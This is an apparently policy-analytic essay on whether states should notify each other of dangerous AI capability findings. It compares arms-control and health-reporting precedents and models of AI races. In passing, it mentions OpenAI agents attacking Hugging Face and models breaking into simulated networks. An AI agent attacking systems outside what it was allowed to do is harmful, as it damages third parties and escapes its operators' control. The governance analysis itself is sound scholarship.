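| Vienna Document 2011 | Its forces and major conventional weapons, with a demonstration of new types | Every December; within a year of deployment for the demonstration | Research, prototypes and test results | Inspections and evaluation visits |
| New START, 2011–2026 | Numbers, types and locations of long-range nuclear missiles, launchers and bombers | Twice a year, with notices of changes in between | Warhead designs | Satellites and up to 18 inspections a year |
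| Biological Weapons Convention declarations | High-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants, past weapons programmes | By 15 April each year | Most details of the research | No routine inspections |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | Date, launch area and impact area | At least 24 hours before launch | Missile type, payload and purpose | Satellites and radar |
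| Early notification convention, 1986 | Time, place and nature of a nuclear accident, then data on the radiation | "Forthwith" | Anything that would not help limit the harm | Other states' radiation monitors |
| International Health Regulations | Events that may become an international health emergency | Within 24 hours of assessing them | Patients' identities | The World Health Organization can ask about outside reports |

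### New weapons: a declaration at deployment

The Vienna Document is a politically binding agreement among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Each December they exchange figures on their troops, tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and helicopters. A state has to provide technical data on a new type of weapon when it announces plans to deploy the weapon or, at the latest, when it first deploys it.

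The first state to deploy a new type must also demonstrate it to the others. OSCE's *Decision No. 11/10 Vienna Document Plus* (2010) sets the deadline at "not later than one year after deployment has started". It also lets states hold the demonstration before formal deployment in exceptional cases. The OSCE explains that the purpose was to save money by combining demonstrations with other events, so this exception was not designed to give early warning. If the normal deadline applied to AI, a state could demonstrate a new model to other states as late as a year after customers had started using it.

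The Vienna Document also lets a state ask another about unusual military activity and requires a reply within 48 hours. Ukraine used this clause in February 2022 to ask Russia about the troops near Ukraine's border. Russia did not answer, and invaded on 24 February. It has not taken part in the annual exchange since 2023.

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was far more detailed. Under Article III, reproduced in the World and Japan Database's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), a new missile became subject to the treaty "when it first leaves a production facility", a bomber when its airframe left the building where it was assembled, and a launcher on a submarine when the submarine was first launched. Each is a physical event that a satellite has some chance of seeing. According to the Arms Control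 Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia also had to tell the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so that American analysts knew when to look.

Inspectors could choose one missile at short notice and count its re-entry vehicles, the casings that each carry a single warhead. The host could cover them to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. A similar compromise might suit AI tests. A foreign tester could watch State A's model attack a simulated network fifty times and count the successes without seeing the prompts that made the attacks work.

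New START also required the two sides to share only what they needed to check its limits. The earlier START I treaty required each side to share nearly all the data that its missiles transmitted during test flights. New START did not restrict new types of missile, so the two sides cut this to recordings from no more than five tests a year each. No treaty limits what an AI model may be able to do, so governments have no obvious way to judge how much information is enough.

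### The right to ask about a "new kind" of weapon

New START listed the types of missile and bomber that existed when the United States and Russia signed it. Either side could build new types that met the treaty's definitions, and these would count towards the limits. Article V covered long-range weapons that fitted none of the definitions. A party that believed "a new kind of strategic offensive arm is emerging" could raise it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two sides discussed disputes.

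This is the closest that arms control comes to a rule about capability jumps. One side's belief that a weapon was new was enough to start a discussion, so nobody had to define "new" in advance. But the state with the new weapon did not have to announce it, and could keep deploying it while the commission talked. During the negotiations, the United States had said that it would not regard future long-range non-nuclear weapons as "new kinds" covered by the treaty.

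Russia's Avangard shows how late a state may disclose a weapon, even one that fits the definitions. Avangard is a glide vehicle that manoeuvres towards its target after a missile has carried it to high speed and released it. Its development began in 2004, according to Dahlgren's *Russia Deploys Avangard Hypersonic Weapon* (2019). Russia mounted it on the SS-19, an old missile already on the treaty's list. TASS's *Russia demonstrates Avangard hypersonic missile system to US* (2019) reported that Russia showed the system to American inspectors from 24 to 26 November 2019 and said it had done so to keep New START "viable and effective". The Kremlin had already announced in 2018 that Avangard was in serial production, according to Dahlgren's *Russia Shows Avangard Hypersonic Weapon to United States* (2019). Earlier reports, cited in The War Zone's *U.S. Inspectors Have Examined Russia's Imminently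 Operational Hypersonic Missile* (2019), said that the first two were already in their silos. The first regiment became operational on 27 December.

The Americans saw Avangard fifteen years after work on it began and a month before it entered service. Russia did not show them two other weapons it had made public in 2018, a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. It maintained that the treaty did not cover these weapons.

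For about a decade both sides otherwise kept to the treaty fairly well. By early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections, but the inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. In response, the United States stopped sending data on the status and location of its missiles that June.

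New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to respect the treaty's main numerical limits for another year, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied. On 11 February, Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. Russia's offer would not by itself have restored the data and inspections that each side needed to check the other's numbers.

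### Biological declarations and the programme they missed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. To help make up for this, its members agreed in 1986 to make annual declarations, which they expanded in 1991. In these, a state lists its high-security laboratories, its research on defence against biological weapons and its vaccine factories. It also reports unusual outbreaks and any offensive programme it has had since 1946.

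These declarations are more like an AI capability finding than a missile count is, because they concern research, most of which has peaceful uses. A laboratory studying anthrax to make a vaccine uses many of the same methods as one trying to make a weapon, so you can't tell which it is from the list of buildings and projects.

In most years of the 2010s, only about four in ten members submitted a declaration, and the share did not pass half until the early 2020s. The obligation is political rather than legal, and a state that ignores it faces no penalty. The forms are also a burden for a small health ministry, so a missing declaration is weak evidence that a country has something to hide.

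The greater failure involved a state that did take part, the Soviet Union. In the early 1970s, around the time it joined the convention, it set up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes that secretly developed biological weapons. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Soviet government submitted declarations from the first round in 1987, naming laboratories but leaving out what some of them were for.

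Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. Russia admitted in its 1992 declaration that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme.

Other governments could not have found the Soviet programme by reading the declaration forms more carefully. A declaration that nobody can check mainly helps honest states reassure one another. If China or the United States announced that an AI model had passed a threshold, the notice would be fairly believable, since a state gains little by inventing such a result, but a notice that no model had passed would be much less believable. The Soviet case also supports protecting employees who report what they know, because a scientist eventually revealed what the state had concealed in its official declarations.

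### Launch notices: a warning that reveals little

Countries that test long-range missiles risk having a test mistaken for an attack. By the 1980s, several American and Soviet agreements dealt with part of this problem. A 1971 agreement covered planned launches towards the other side's territory. A 1972 agreement covered hazards at sea, but under it a country could issue a notice closing an area of ocean without giving a reason. In 1982 President Reagan proposed that each side announce every launch, and the two governments signed an agreement to do so on 31 May 1988.

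The *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, published by the U.S. Department of State, requires a state to announce a planned missile launch but to give few details. At least 24 hours ahead, the state must give the date, the launch area and the impact area. For a launch from a submarine, it need only name the sea or the quarter of the ocean. It decides for itself how large to draw the impact area. A notice is valid for four days, so a short delay needs no further message. The state does not have to say which missile it is testing, what the missile carries or what engineers hope to learn.

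Giving advance notice of a missile launch reveals almost nothing, because the other side's satellites will detect the launch anyway. The notice is useful because an officer who sees a missile rise from the announced area on the announced day has good reason not to panic. But it must reach that officer. In January 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before the rocket fell into the sea. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the operators.

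This agreement has outlasted the more ambitious ones. In 2023, when the United States stopped sending data under New START, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said Russia would keep giving notice of launches to avoid dangerous escalation, China Daily reported. Russia tested its Sarmat missile on 12 May 2026, three months after New START expired. The Kremlin's spokesman replied "of course" when asked whether Moscow had notified other countries, according to Vedomosti's *Песков* (2026). TAG24's *Russia tests long-range missile as expiration of US nuclear treaty lifts restrictions* also reported the Kremlin's claim that it had told the United States.

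Russia has used the channel even when attacking a third country. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile, a class that the 1988 agreement does not cover, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia pre-notified US of Oreshnik missile strike before attack on Dnipro*, the Pentagon confirmed that Russia had given brief notice through the nuclear risk reduction channel, and the Kremlin said the notice came 30 minutes before the launch. It did not protect Dnipro, but it made Washington less likely to mistake the launch for something worse.

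Extending launch notification to all countries has been harder. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other states called on all countries to give at least a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal, according to the Russian state outlet RT (*В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026).

Launch notices do not translate into capability warnings, because a warning that a model can break into networks would reveal something a rival would not otherwise see. A more limited notice might still help prevent a misunderstanding. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, officials in Beijing could have taken it for an American government operation. Before a large cyber evaluation, State A could give State C the dates and a telephone number, without any results. Article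 VIII of New START was similar in that it required a state to act if it thought its own actions might look ambiguous, for example by explaining them in advance.

### Chernobyl and the duty to report an accident

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The authorities began to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat about 36 hours later, but told no other country. On the morning of 28 April a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. The Swedes first suspected their own reactor. When other stations reported high readings, the Swedes worked out from the wind that the source was in the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and Moscow at first issued a denial. At 9 p.m. that day Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences.

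Nearly 68 hours had passed since the explosion. In that time, people in several countries could have kept children indoors or kept cows off contaminated grass if anyone had told them to.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It applies when an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state where the accident happens must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must then supply what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and the likely course of the accident. It can ask recipients to keep some of this confidential. Each member must name a contact point that is available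 at all hours.

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident sets no deadline in hours and provides for no inspections. Notification is voluntary for accidents outside the convention's definition, including accidents with nuclear weapons. The main check is that radiation travels and other countries can measure it, but a state may still not admit to an accident. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Researchers later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible. The levels were harmless in most of Europe, so it is arguable whether the convention required Russia to notify other states.

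The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers accidents that are likely to release radiation, so the duty to notify can begin before any radiation crosses a border. It does not cover a discovery that an accident is possible. In 1983, engineers at Ignalina, another Soviet plant, found in tests that inserting the control rods in a Chernobyl-type reactor could briefly raise its power instead of lowering it. That effect contributed to the Chernobyl explosion three years later. The Ignalina finding closely resembles a worrying test result at an AI laboratory, because it came before any harm and concerned a design in use elsewhere. Even if the convention had existed in 1983, it would not have required the Soviet Union to tell anyone. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, partly fills this gap by having states review reports on one another's plants, but only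 every three years.

### Annex 2: four questions about an outbreak

The International Health Regulations come closest to providing a method for deciding which unexpected events to report. States adopted the current version in 2005, after China took about three months to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about the outbreak of what was later named SARS. The earlier regulations covered only a short list of diseases, which could not have included a new disease such as SARS.

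Annex 2 keeps a list but adds a test for everything else. Four diseases always require a notification: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. For other events, officials ask four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

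If they answer yes to any two, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A national authority should assess an urgent report within 48 hours, so the WHO should hear within about three days.

The annex gives examples of "unusual or unexpected" events rather than a numerical threshold. An event is unusual if its cause or route of transmission is unknown, if patients are sicker than expected or have odd symptoms, or if the disease is out of place for the area, season or population. It is unexpected if the country had already eliminated the disease or never reported it before. The baseline is therefore local, so a few cases of cholera may be routine in a country that has them every year and alarming in one that has had none for decades. Officials can usually tell whether an event is unusual because health services have kept records of ordinary years, although a country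 with poor records may not notice.

Even if a country decides that it does not have to report an event, the WHO may act on reports from other sources and ask the country to verify them. The country then has 24 hours to give a first reply. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a public statement by the Wuhan health authorities about cases of pneumonia. The WHO asked the Chinese government for information the next day and received it on 3 January.

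Countries also have reason to fear how others will respond to a notification, which may discourage prompt reporting. On 24 November 2021, South Africa told the WHO about a new coronavirus variant, soon named Omicron. Within days, many countries had banned flights from southern Africa, though the variant was already spreading elsewhere. States are supposed to justify such measures under the regulations, but the regulations cannot stop them.

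### An illustration: Annex 2 applied to an AI finding

The following exercise is invented, since no government uses Annex 2 in this way. The first case is State A's model, which broke into a simulated company network. The second is a model that proves theorems far better than anyone forecast but shows no dangerous ability. Its developer will also sell access worldwide.

| Annex 2 question | Version for an AI finding | State A's model | The mathematics model |
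|---|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | Could the capability cause severe harm? | Yes | No |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Is this the first model to do it, or is it far above an agreed baseline? | No, other models have done it | Yes |
| Is there a risk of international spread? | Could people abroad soon use the capability? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Might a state restrict trade because of it? | Possibly | No |
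| Two or more yes answers? | | Notify | Notify |

The question about serious impact applies well to AI models. Officials would judge what someone could do with the capability, as they would under an agreed threshold for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The question about surprise only partly applies to AI. There is no agreed record of ordinary years for AI, and a model's lead over the trend can be one month or five depending on the baseline. But "never reported before" works for models as well as for diseases, since whether any earlier model had taken over a particular simulated network is a matter of fact. Surprise is also only one of the four questions, so State A would have to report its model even though others had already done the same thing.

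The question about spread would work poorly for AI models in its original form. It helps distinguish between disease outbreaks because most of them stay local, but nearly every commercial model is available abroad within days of its release, so the answer would nearly always be yes. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible sets of answers, and 11 of them contain the two or more yeses that lead to a notification. If the answer on spread is always yes, only 8 sets remain and 7 of them lead to a notification, which is why the harmless mathematics model ended up on the list.

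A narrower question would be whether people abroad could use the capability without safeguards before defenders had time to prepare. They clearly could if the model were open-weight. If it were closed, the answer would depend on how well the developer protects it against theft and how soon an open-weight model of similar ability is likely to follow. Open-weight models have recently lagged closed ones by about four to seven months on cyber tasks, so State A might well answer yes.

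The question about travel and trade does not carry over to AI. It matters in health because other countries may punish the one that reports. With AI, the reporting state may impose the restriction itself, as in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's models. A state should not be able to create or avoid a duty to warn by changing its own export rules.

The version for AI would then have three questions. A state would notify others if the capability could cause severe harm and the answer to at least one of the other two questions was yes. State A would still report its model. The mathematics model would no longer require notification, though governments might want to discuss it for other reasons. As in Annex 2, there would also be a short list of capabilities that always required a warning.

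The time limits would be tight but workable. GPT-6 Astra needed a total of 41 hours to break into the official version of a browser, so repeating that one result would take up most of a 48-hour assessment, though a state could send a preliminary notice first. It would be harder for State A's government to learn of the result in the first place. Doctors and laboratories in most countries must report certain diseases to the health authorities, but State A's developer may have no duty to report anything until there is an incident.

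### Counting missiles and testing models

Critics have long objected that AI is too unlike nuclear weapons for such comparisons to help. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The main objections in the review are that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, comes largely from private companies and changes fast, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

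Two differences between arms control and AI seem to matter most for warnings between states. One is that inspectors can count missiles, while testers have to infer what a model can do. An American and a Russian looking at the same uncovered missile would have agreed on the number of warheads, but two teams testing the same model with different tools may not agree on its score. Before there were satellites, Americans badly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. Better cameras corrected that error, but no instrument can yet do the same for estimates of what a model can do.

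The other difference is timing. States have usually agreed to declare what they have deployed or, at the earliest, what has left the factory, rather than new laboratory findings. The delay did little harm with missiles, which took years to go from design to silo, but State A has only six weeks between the finding and the release. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn of a capability only after training, or even after deployment. There may be no stage, equivalent to a missile leaving the factory, at which somebody knows what a model can do.

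Belfield nevertheless finds the nuclear comparison appealing, because training a frontier model requires enormous, visible and expensive data centres. The AI chip supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each sensitive item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three. States could declare large data centres and training runs much as they once declared missile bases. This is a good reply but a limited one, because such declarations, like the EU's notices of large models, would leave out what a model can do. Belfield accepts that the case would weaken if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for so much computing power in one place.

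Hatz replies more generally that many of the 43 works use nuclear history in ways that do not depend on a close likeness. They draw on it for terms to describe strategic problems and for examples of what has failed. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took similar ones seriously. Finding that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. The biological declarations may be the most instructive precedent by that standard, since anyone proposing unverified annual reports on AI capabilities can see how those declarations turned out.

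In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto argues that states should use the Vienna Document as a guide when they design confidence-building measures for military AI, because openness and predictability reduce the risk that one side misreads the other. This argument is stronger for systems that armed forces have already fielded than for a company's unreleased model, which the government may know little about and which might never have a military use.

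The right to ask may be the feature most worth borrowing. Under the Vienna Document, New START and the health regulations, a state or an international body can raise a suspicion without waiting for the other side to report anything. An AI agreement could give State B the same right. If its institute noticed a sudden improvement in State A's models, or its intelligence service heard that a release had been delayed, State B could ask why, and State A would have 48 hours to give a first answer. State A could lie, or it could ignore the question, as Russia did in February 2022. But Russia's silence gave the governments that had asked one more reason to prepare.

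## Whether a warning speeds up the race

State A would reveal something about its position in the race if it honestly answered a question from State C about a sudden improvement in its models, or if it sent a warning unasked. Opponents of warnings fear that State C would respond by speeding up its own programme and taking less care over safety. The danger depends on what the warning contains, how far behind State C is, and what State C already knew.

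### Four facts that a warning can reveal

A notice about State A's network-breaking model would show at least that such a capability is possible. State C could then fund its own attempt with less fear of wasting the money. Soviet leaders knew about the American atomic bomb project from spies, but they made their own programme a top priority only in August 1945, after Hiroshima had proved that a bomb would work. Such proof is valuable only the first time, however, and other models had taken over simulated networks before State A's did. The notice would therefore tell State C almost nothing new about whether the capability is possible.

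The notice would also show that State A has the capability. That fact would not help State C's engineers build anything, but its politicians could use it to argue for more money or fewer safety checks, and its spies would know which company to target.

If the notice gave the date of the discovery and State C's best model passed the same test four months later, State C would know it was four months behind on that ability. A series of dated notices would show whether the gap was growing. Hospitals need to know when attackers might get the model, not when the ability was discovered.

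The most useful thing State C could learn is how State A's developer produced the capability, including the training methods, data and computing power. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites an estimate that spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two. Defenders don't need to know how the developer produced the capability. The prompts and tools used to elicit it are a harder case, because State B's testers need them to check the result, but State C could use them right away to get more out of its own models.

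A warning that helps a hospital can therefore leave out most of what would help a rival developer. The warning also gives State C a head start of six weeks at most, because customers will have State A's model by then and State C will see for itself what the model can do. If the developer planned to keep the model for its own research, the head start could be a year or more.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

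The best-known argument that such knowledge makes a race more dangerous comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The race has four variables:

- Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
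- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- The upper limit µ shows how much ability matters. When µ is large, a team gains little by cutting corners.

The team with the highest c − s, its capability minus its safety level, wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

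When two teams are bitter rivals, with e = 1 and µ = 2, both choose complete safety if neither knows either team's capability. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.005, but the added risk of disaster would cancel that gain. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1.

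| Capabilities of the two teams | Disaster risk if they know nothing | If each knows its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 1.5 and 0.4 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A warning moves the teams from the third column towards the fourth. If they discover that they are close, each has a reason to cut safety a little further than the other, and the winner ends up with very little safety. If they are far apart, the weaker team cannot catch up without taking more risk than is worthwhile, so the leader can be careful. In this example the first effect is stronger on average, so knowing how close they are does more harm than good.

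In some races, however, Armstrong and colleagues found that teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. This happens when enmity and µ are both low. With both at 0.5, knowing everyone's capability lowers the risk of disaster from 78 to 67 per cent. The risk is lowest, at 50 per cent, when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, but no warning policy can bring that about because State A's developer has already tested its model.

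The race is also much simpler than the one State A is in. It has one prize, the better score always wins, and the teams cannot make agreements. Real developers release a new model every few months, and a company that is behind in March may be ahead in June.

### When the weaker side can win by luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of this set-up but allowed for luck. Two states compete, and each one's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety. The chance that the first state wins is

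P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 1, a state with a lead of 0.5 wins 62 per cent of the time. If m is 6, it wins 95 per cent of the time. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the earlier race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is safer when states know each other's positions, unless decisiveness (how much small leads, rather than luck, determine the winner) is high. In their main example, with strong enmity, the changeover comes at a decisiveness of m = 6. If luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains a state little, so even close rivals stay fairly careful when they learn how close they are. In a secret race, the state most tempted to gamble is one that believes it is far behind. If that belief is wrong, the state is also less likely to gamble once it learns its real position. But if small leads decide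 everything, rivals that know they are close will cut safety sharply.

Decisiveness is hard to measure, but it tends to rise as people learn what the remaining steps are. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and went on to spend heavily. Competition in cyber abilities looks less decisive, because developers cannot reliably predict which abilities a new model will have, and open-weight models have recently caught up within months. The theory therefore weakly favours telling State C about State A's finding.

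A warning may itself make the race more decisive, meaning that the same lead gives a higher chance of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries racing towards superintelligence, in which the leader's chance of winning depends on its lead divided by the uncertainty about the technology. A lead of 1 gives it a 62 per cent chance when uncertainty is 2, but 88 per cent when uncertainty is 0.5. Proof that a capability exists removes some of this uncertainty. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat decisiveness as fixed, but acknowledge that it could change during a real race.

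The other factor is hostility. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another analysis of technology races, concludes that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, will not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raised the risk when hostility was high. A very hostile rival that learned it was far behind might take the risk instead of giving up.

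### Information that helps rivals slow down

These races leave out a reason for sharing information, which is that rivals may want to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible once the better AI gets ahead of safety research. Each firm sees the other's progress only when a new system is deployed, after a lag of length L. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can therefore race unseen and build a lead of

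L × (1 − g)

where g is the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible development. If the lag is six months and safety research moves at half speed, the firm gains the equivalent of three months of flat-out development before its rival can react.

The length of the lag matters only when the risk of disaster is neither low nor very high. In that range, the firms keep holding back only if the lag is short enough. With a lower risk they race however short the lag is, and with a higher one they can hold back however long it is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to shorten the lag, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A government notice about an unreleased model would also shorten the lag, provided the other side believed it.

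*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, gives a reason for caution. In its model, two firms race until each stops for good, and each learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is too long, both may race until disaster strikes. A shorter delay usually helps, but not when the firms only partly trust each other. Each may then prefer to let the other stop first, since it will soon find out and can follow. The delay has to be shorter still before stopping first becomes attractive again.

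In that race, it helps to learn that a rival has stopped, but a capability warning normally reports only that the rival has advanced. If State A's developer had postponed its release or paused training, the notice should include that. The wording may also matter. A RAND analysis treats the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks, and a warning can change both perceptions. State C would probably react differently to "our model attacks networks better than any other" than to "our model attacked a network and we are not sure we can control it".

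Experimental evidence gives some support to the concern that warnings could speed up the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more immediate money, but added to a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The paper attributes unsafe choices partly to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, rather than to attitudes to risk alone. However, each participant's risk affected only that participant, whereas an AI disaster could harm both sides. Governments also have advisers and more time to think.

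Teams in a simulation game called Intelligence Rising play governments and technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes turned to military action, in effect a preventive attack. A game like this can show that a reaction is plausible, but not how likely it is.

### The missile gap and Sputnik

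Each side can cite a historical case, and both cases began in October 1957. That month the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". He hoped that Americans would give way if they thought they were far behind. But the fear of a "missile gap" helped to drive an American build-up. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. Better intelligence in 1961 showed that it had four, compared with 40 in the United States.

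Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race if it had credibly shared its true capabilities. This is only partly convincing. American ignorance of those capabilities helped to start the missile programme, but the United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after Washington had learned the truth.

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, is an example on the other side. Before the Soviet Union launched it on 4 October 1957, both countries knew that the other had a satellite programme, and President Eisenhower had not treated the American one as urgent. He gave it priority after Sputnik because a rival had succeeded first; Washington already knew that a satellite was possible. An American satellite failed on launch in December, and another reached orbit in January, less than four months after Sputnik.

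The two cases are connected, because Sputnik was launched on a version of the Soviet long-range missile. The launch proved that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket but did not show how many it had, and Americans feared the worst. This is a reason for State A not to send a notice that announces a breakthrough without saying how large it is.

Secrecy has sometimes avoided a race. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that its rivals did not start programmes in response. They chose their cases to illustrate their theory, so this one cannot test it.

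### "They already know"

Many people will answer the objection about race position by saying that American developers already publish this information. They publish system cards, which describe what a new model did in tests, and announce when a model reaches one of their thresholds. After OpenAI's public announcement about Astra, for example, a notice from Washington would hardly have sped up a Chinese programme.

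This is a good argument when the model has been released, but companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate, so a rival may discount what they publish. A formal notice from the American government would give the rival new information by showing that Washington believed the claim.

The argument fails for models that a company uses only internally. Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a company that keeps its best model for its own research may publish nothing about it for months. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress showed that counting unreleased models can make a company's progress look faster than public data suggest. Rivals know least about these models, so a warning about one would reveal the most.

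It also fails for states whose developers publish less. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without any cyber results. If China had sent a notice about that model before its release, Washington would have learned far more than Beijing learns from an American notice about a model with a long system card. The same rule would therefore make China reveal more new information than the United States. This imbalance mostly ends when a Chinese developer publishes a model's parameters, because American testers can then examine the model themselves.

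If the information really is public, a warning also does less good, because State B could have read it too. The warning may still get the information to the right official quickly. The email that sat in the Australian system for days shows that this has some value.

### What silence gives away

Suppose State C thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that State A has found a dangerous capability in the past three months, and no warning arrives. State C should lower its estimate to about 8 per cent if State A reports 80 per cent of such findings, but only to about 26 per cent if State A reports 20 per cent of them. The more faithfully State A keeps its promise to warn, the more State C learns from its silence. If State C already has the capability, it can conclude that it is probably ahead.

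A state that warns others only when it suits its interests can reveal even more by staying silent. Suppose State A has reported every cyber finding for two years. Then its leading developer postpones a release without explanation, its researchers stop publishing on one subject, and State A issues no warning. State C could reasonably guess that State A has found something too valuable to share.

Secrecy has alerted a rival before. American physicists began to conceal their results on nuclear fission around 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on the subject had disappeared from Western journals, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

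State A could send a report every month whether or not it had found anything. Outsiders would then learn nothing from seeing a message go out, but State C would still learn from each report whether State A had found anything. A better solution is to define in advance what the duty to warn covers. If both states have agreed that it covers only cyberattacks and biological weapons, State C learns nothing from State A's silence about other abilities. Within those two fields, State A would have to report every time and accept that State C could infer from its silence that it had found nothing.

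### Ways to limit the leak

State A could report only a coarse category, saying that a model had reached an agreed cyber level without giving the score, the developer's name or the date of discovery. It could also leave out the country and say only that attackers may have this ability within six months, much as the Five Eyes agencies did in June 2026. State C might guess the source, since few countries have frontier developers, but it would lack confirmation. But a rival told only that a model is "above the line" may imagine the worst, as happened with Sputnik. Each category should therefore have an upper limit as well as a lower one, for example "can take over a weakly defended company network but has failed against well-defended ones".

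Delaying the warning is a poor way to limit the leak. If State A waited three weeks, State C would have three weeks of advance knowledge instead of six, but so would State B's hospitals. Waiting makes sense only if the lost weeks would have helped the rival more than the defenders. For cyber abilities, they seem likely to help the defenders more, since hospitals can patch a good deal of software in three weeks, while a developer that is months behind gains little from the extra time. If State A always waited, it would also lengthen the lag that makes mutual restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis. State A would do better to send the warning at once and withhold the technical methods, perhaps permanently.

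In a simultaneous exchange, neither state has to disclose first. Each writes a statement of what its developers' models can do, adds random characters so that nobody can guess the text, and sends a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The fingerprint is a short code that does not reveal the statement but would no longer match if anyone changed a word. Once both fingerprints have arrived, the states send the statements. Each state must therefore decide what to admit before it can read the other's admissions, though either can lie.

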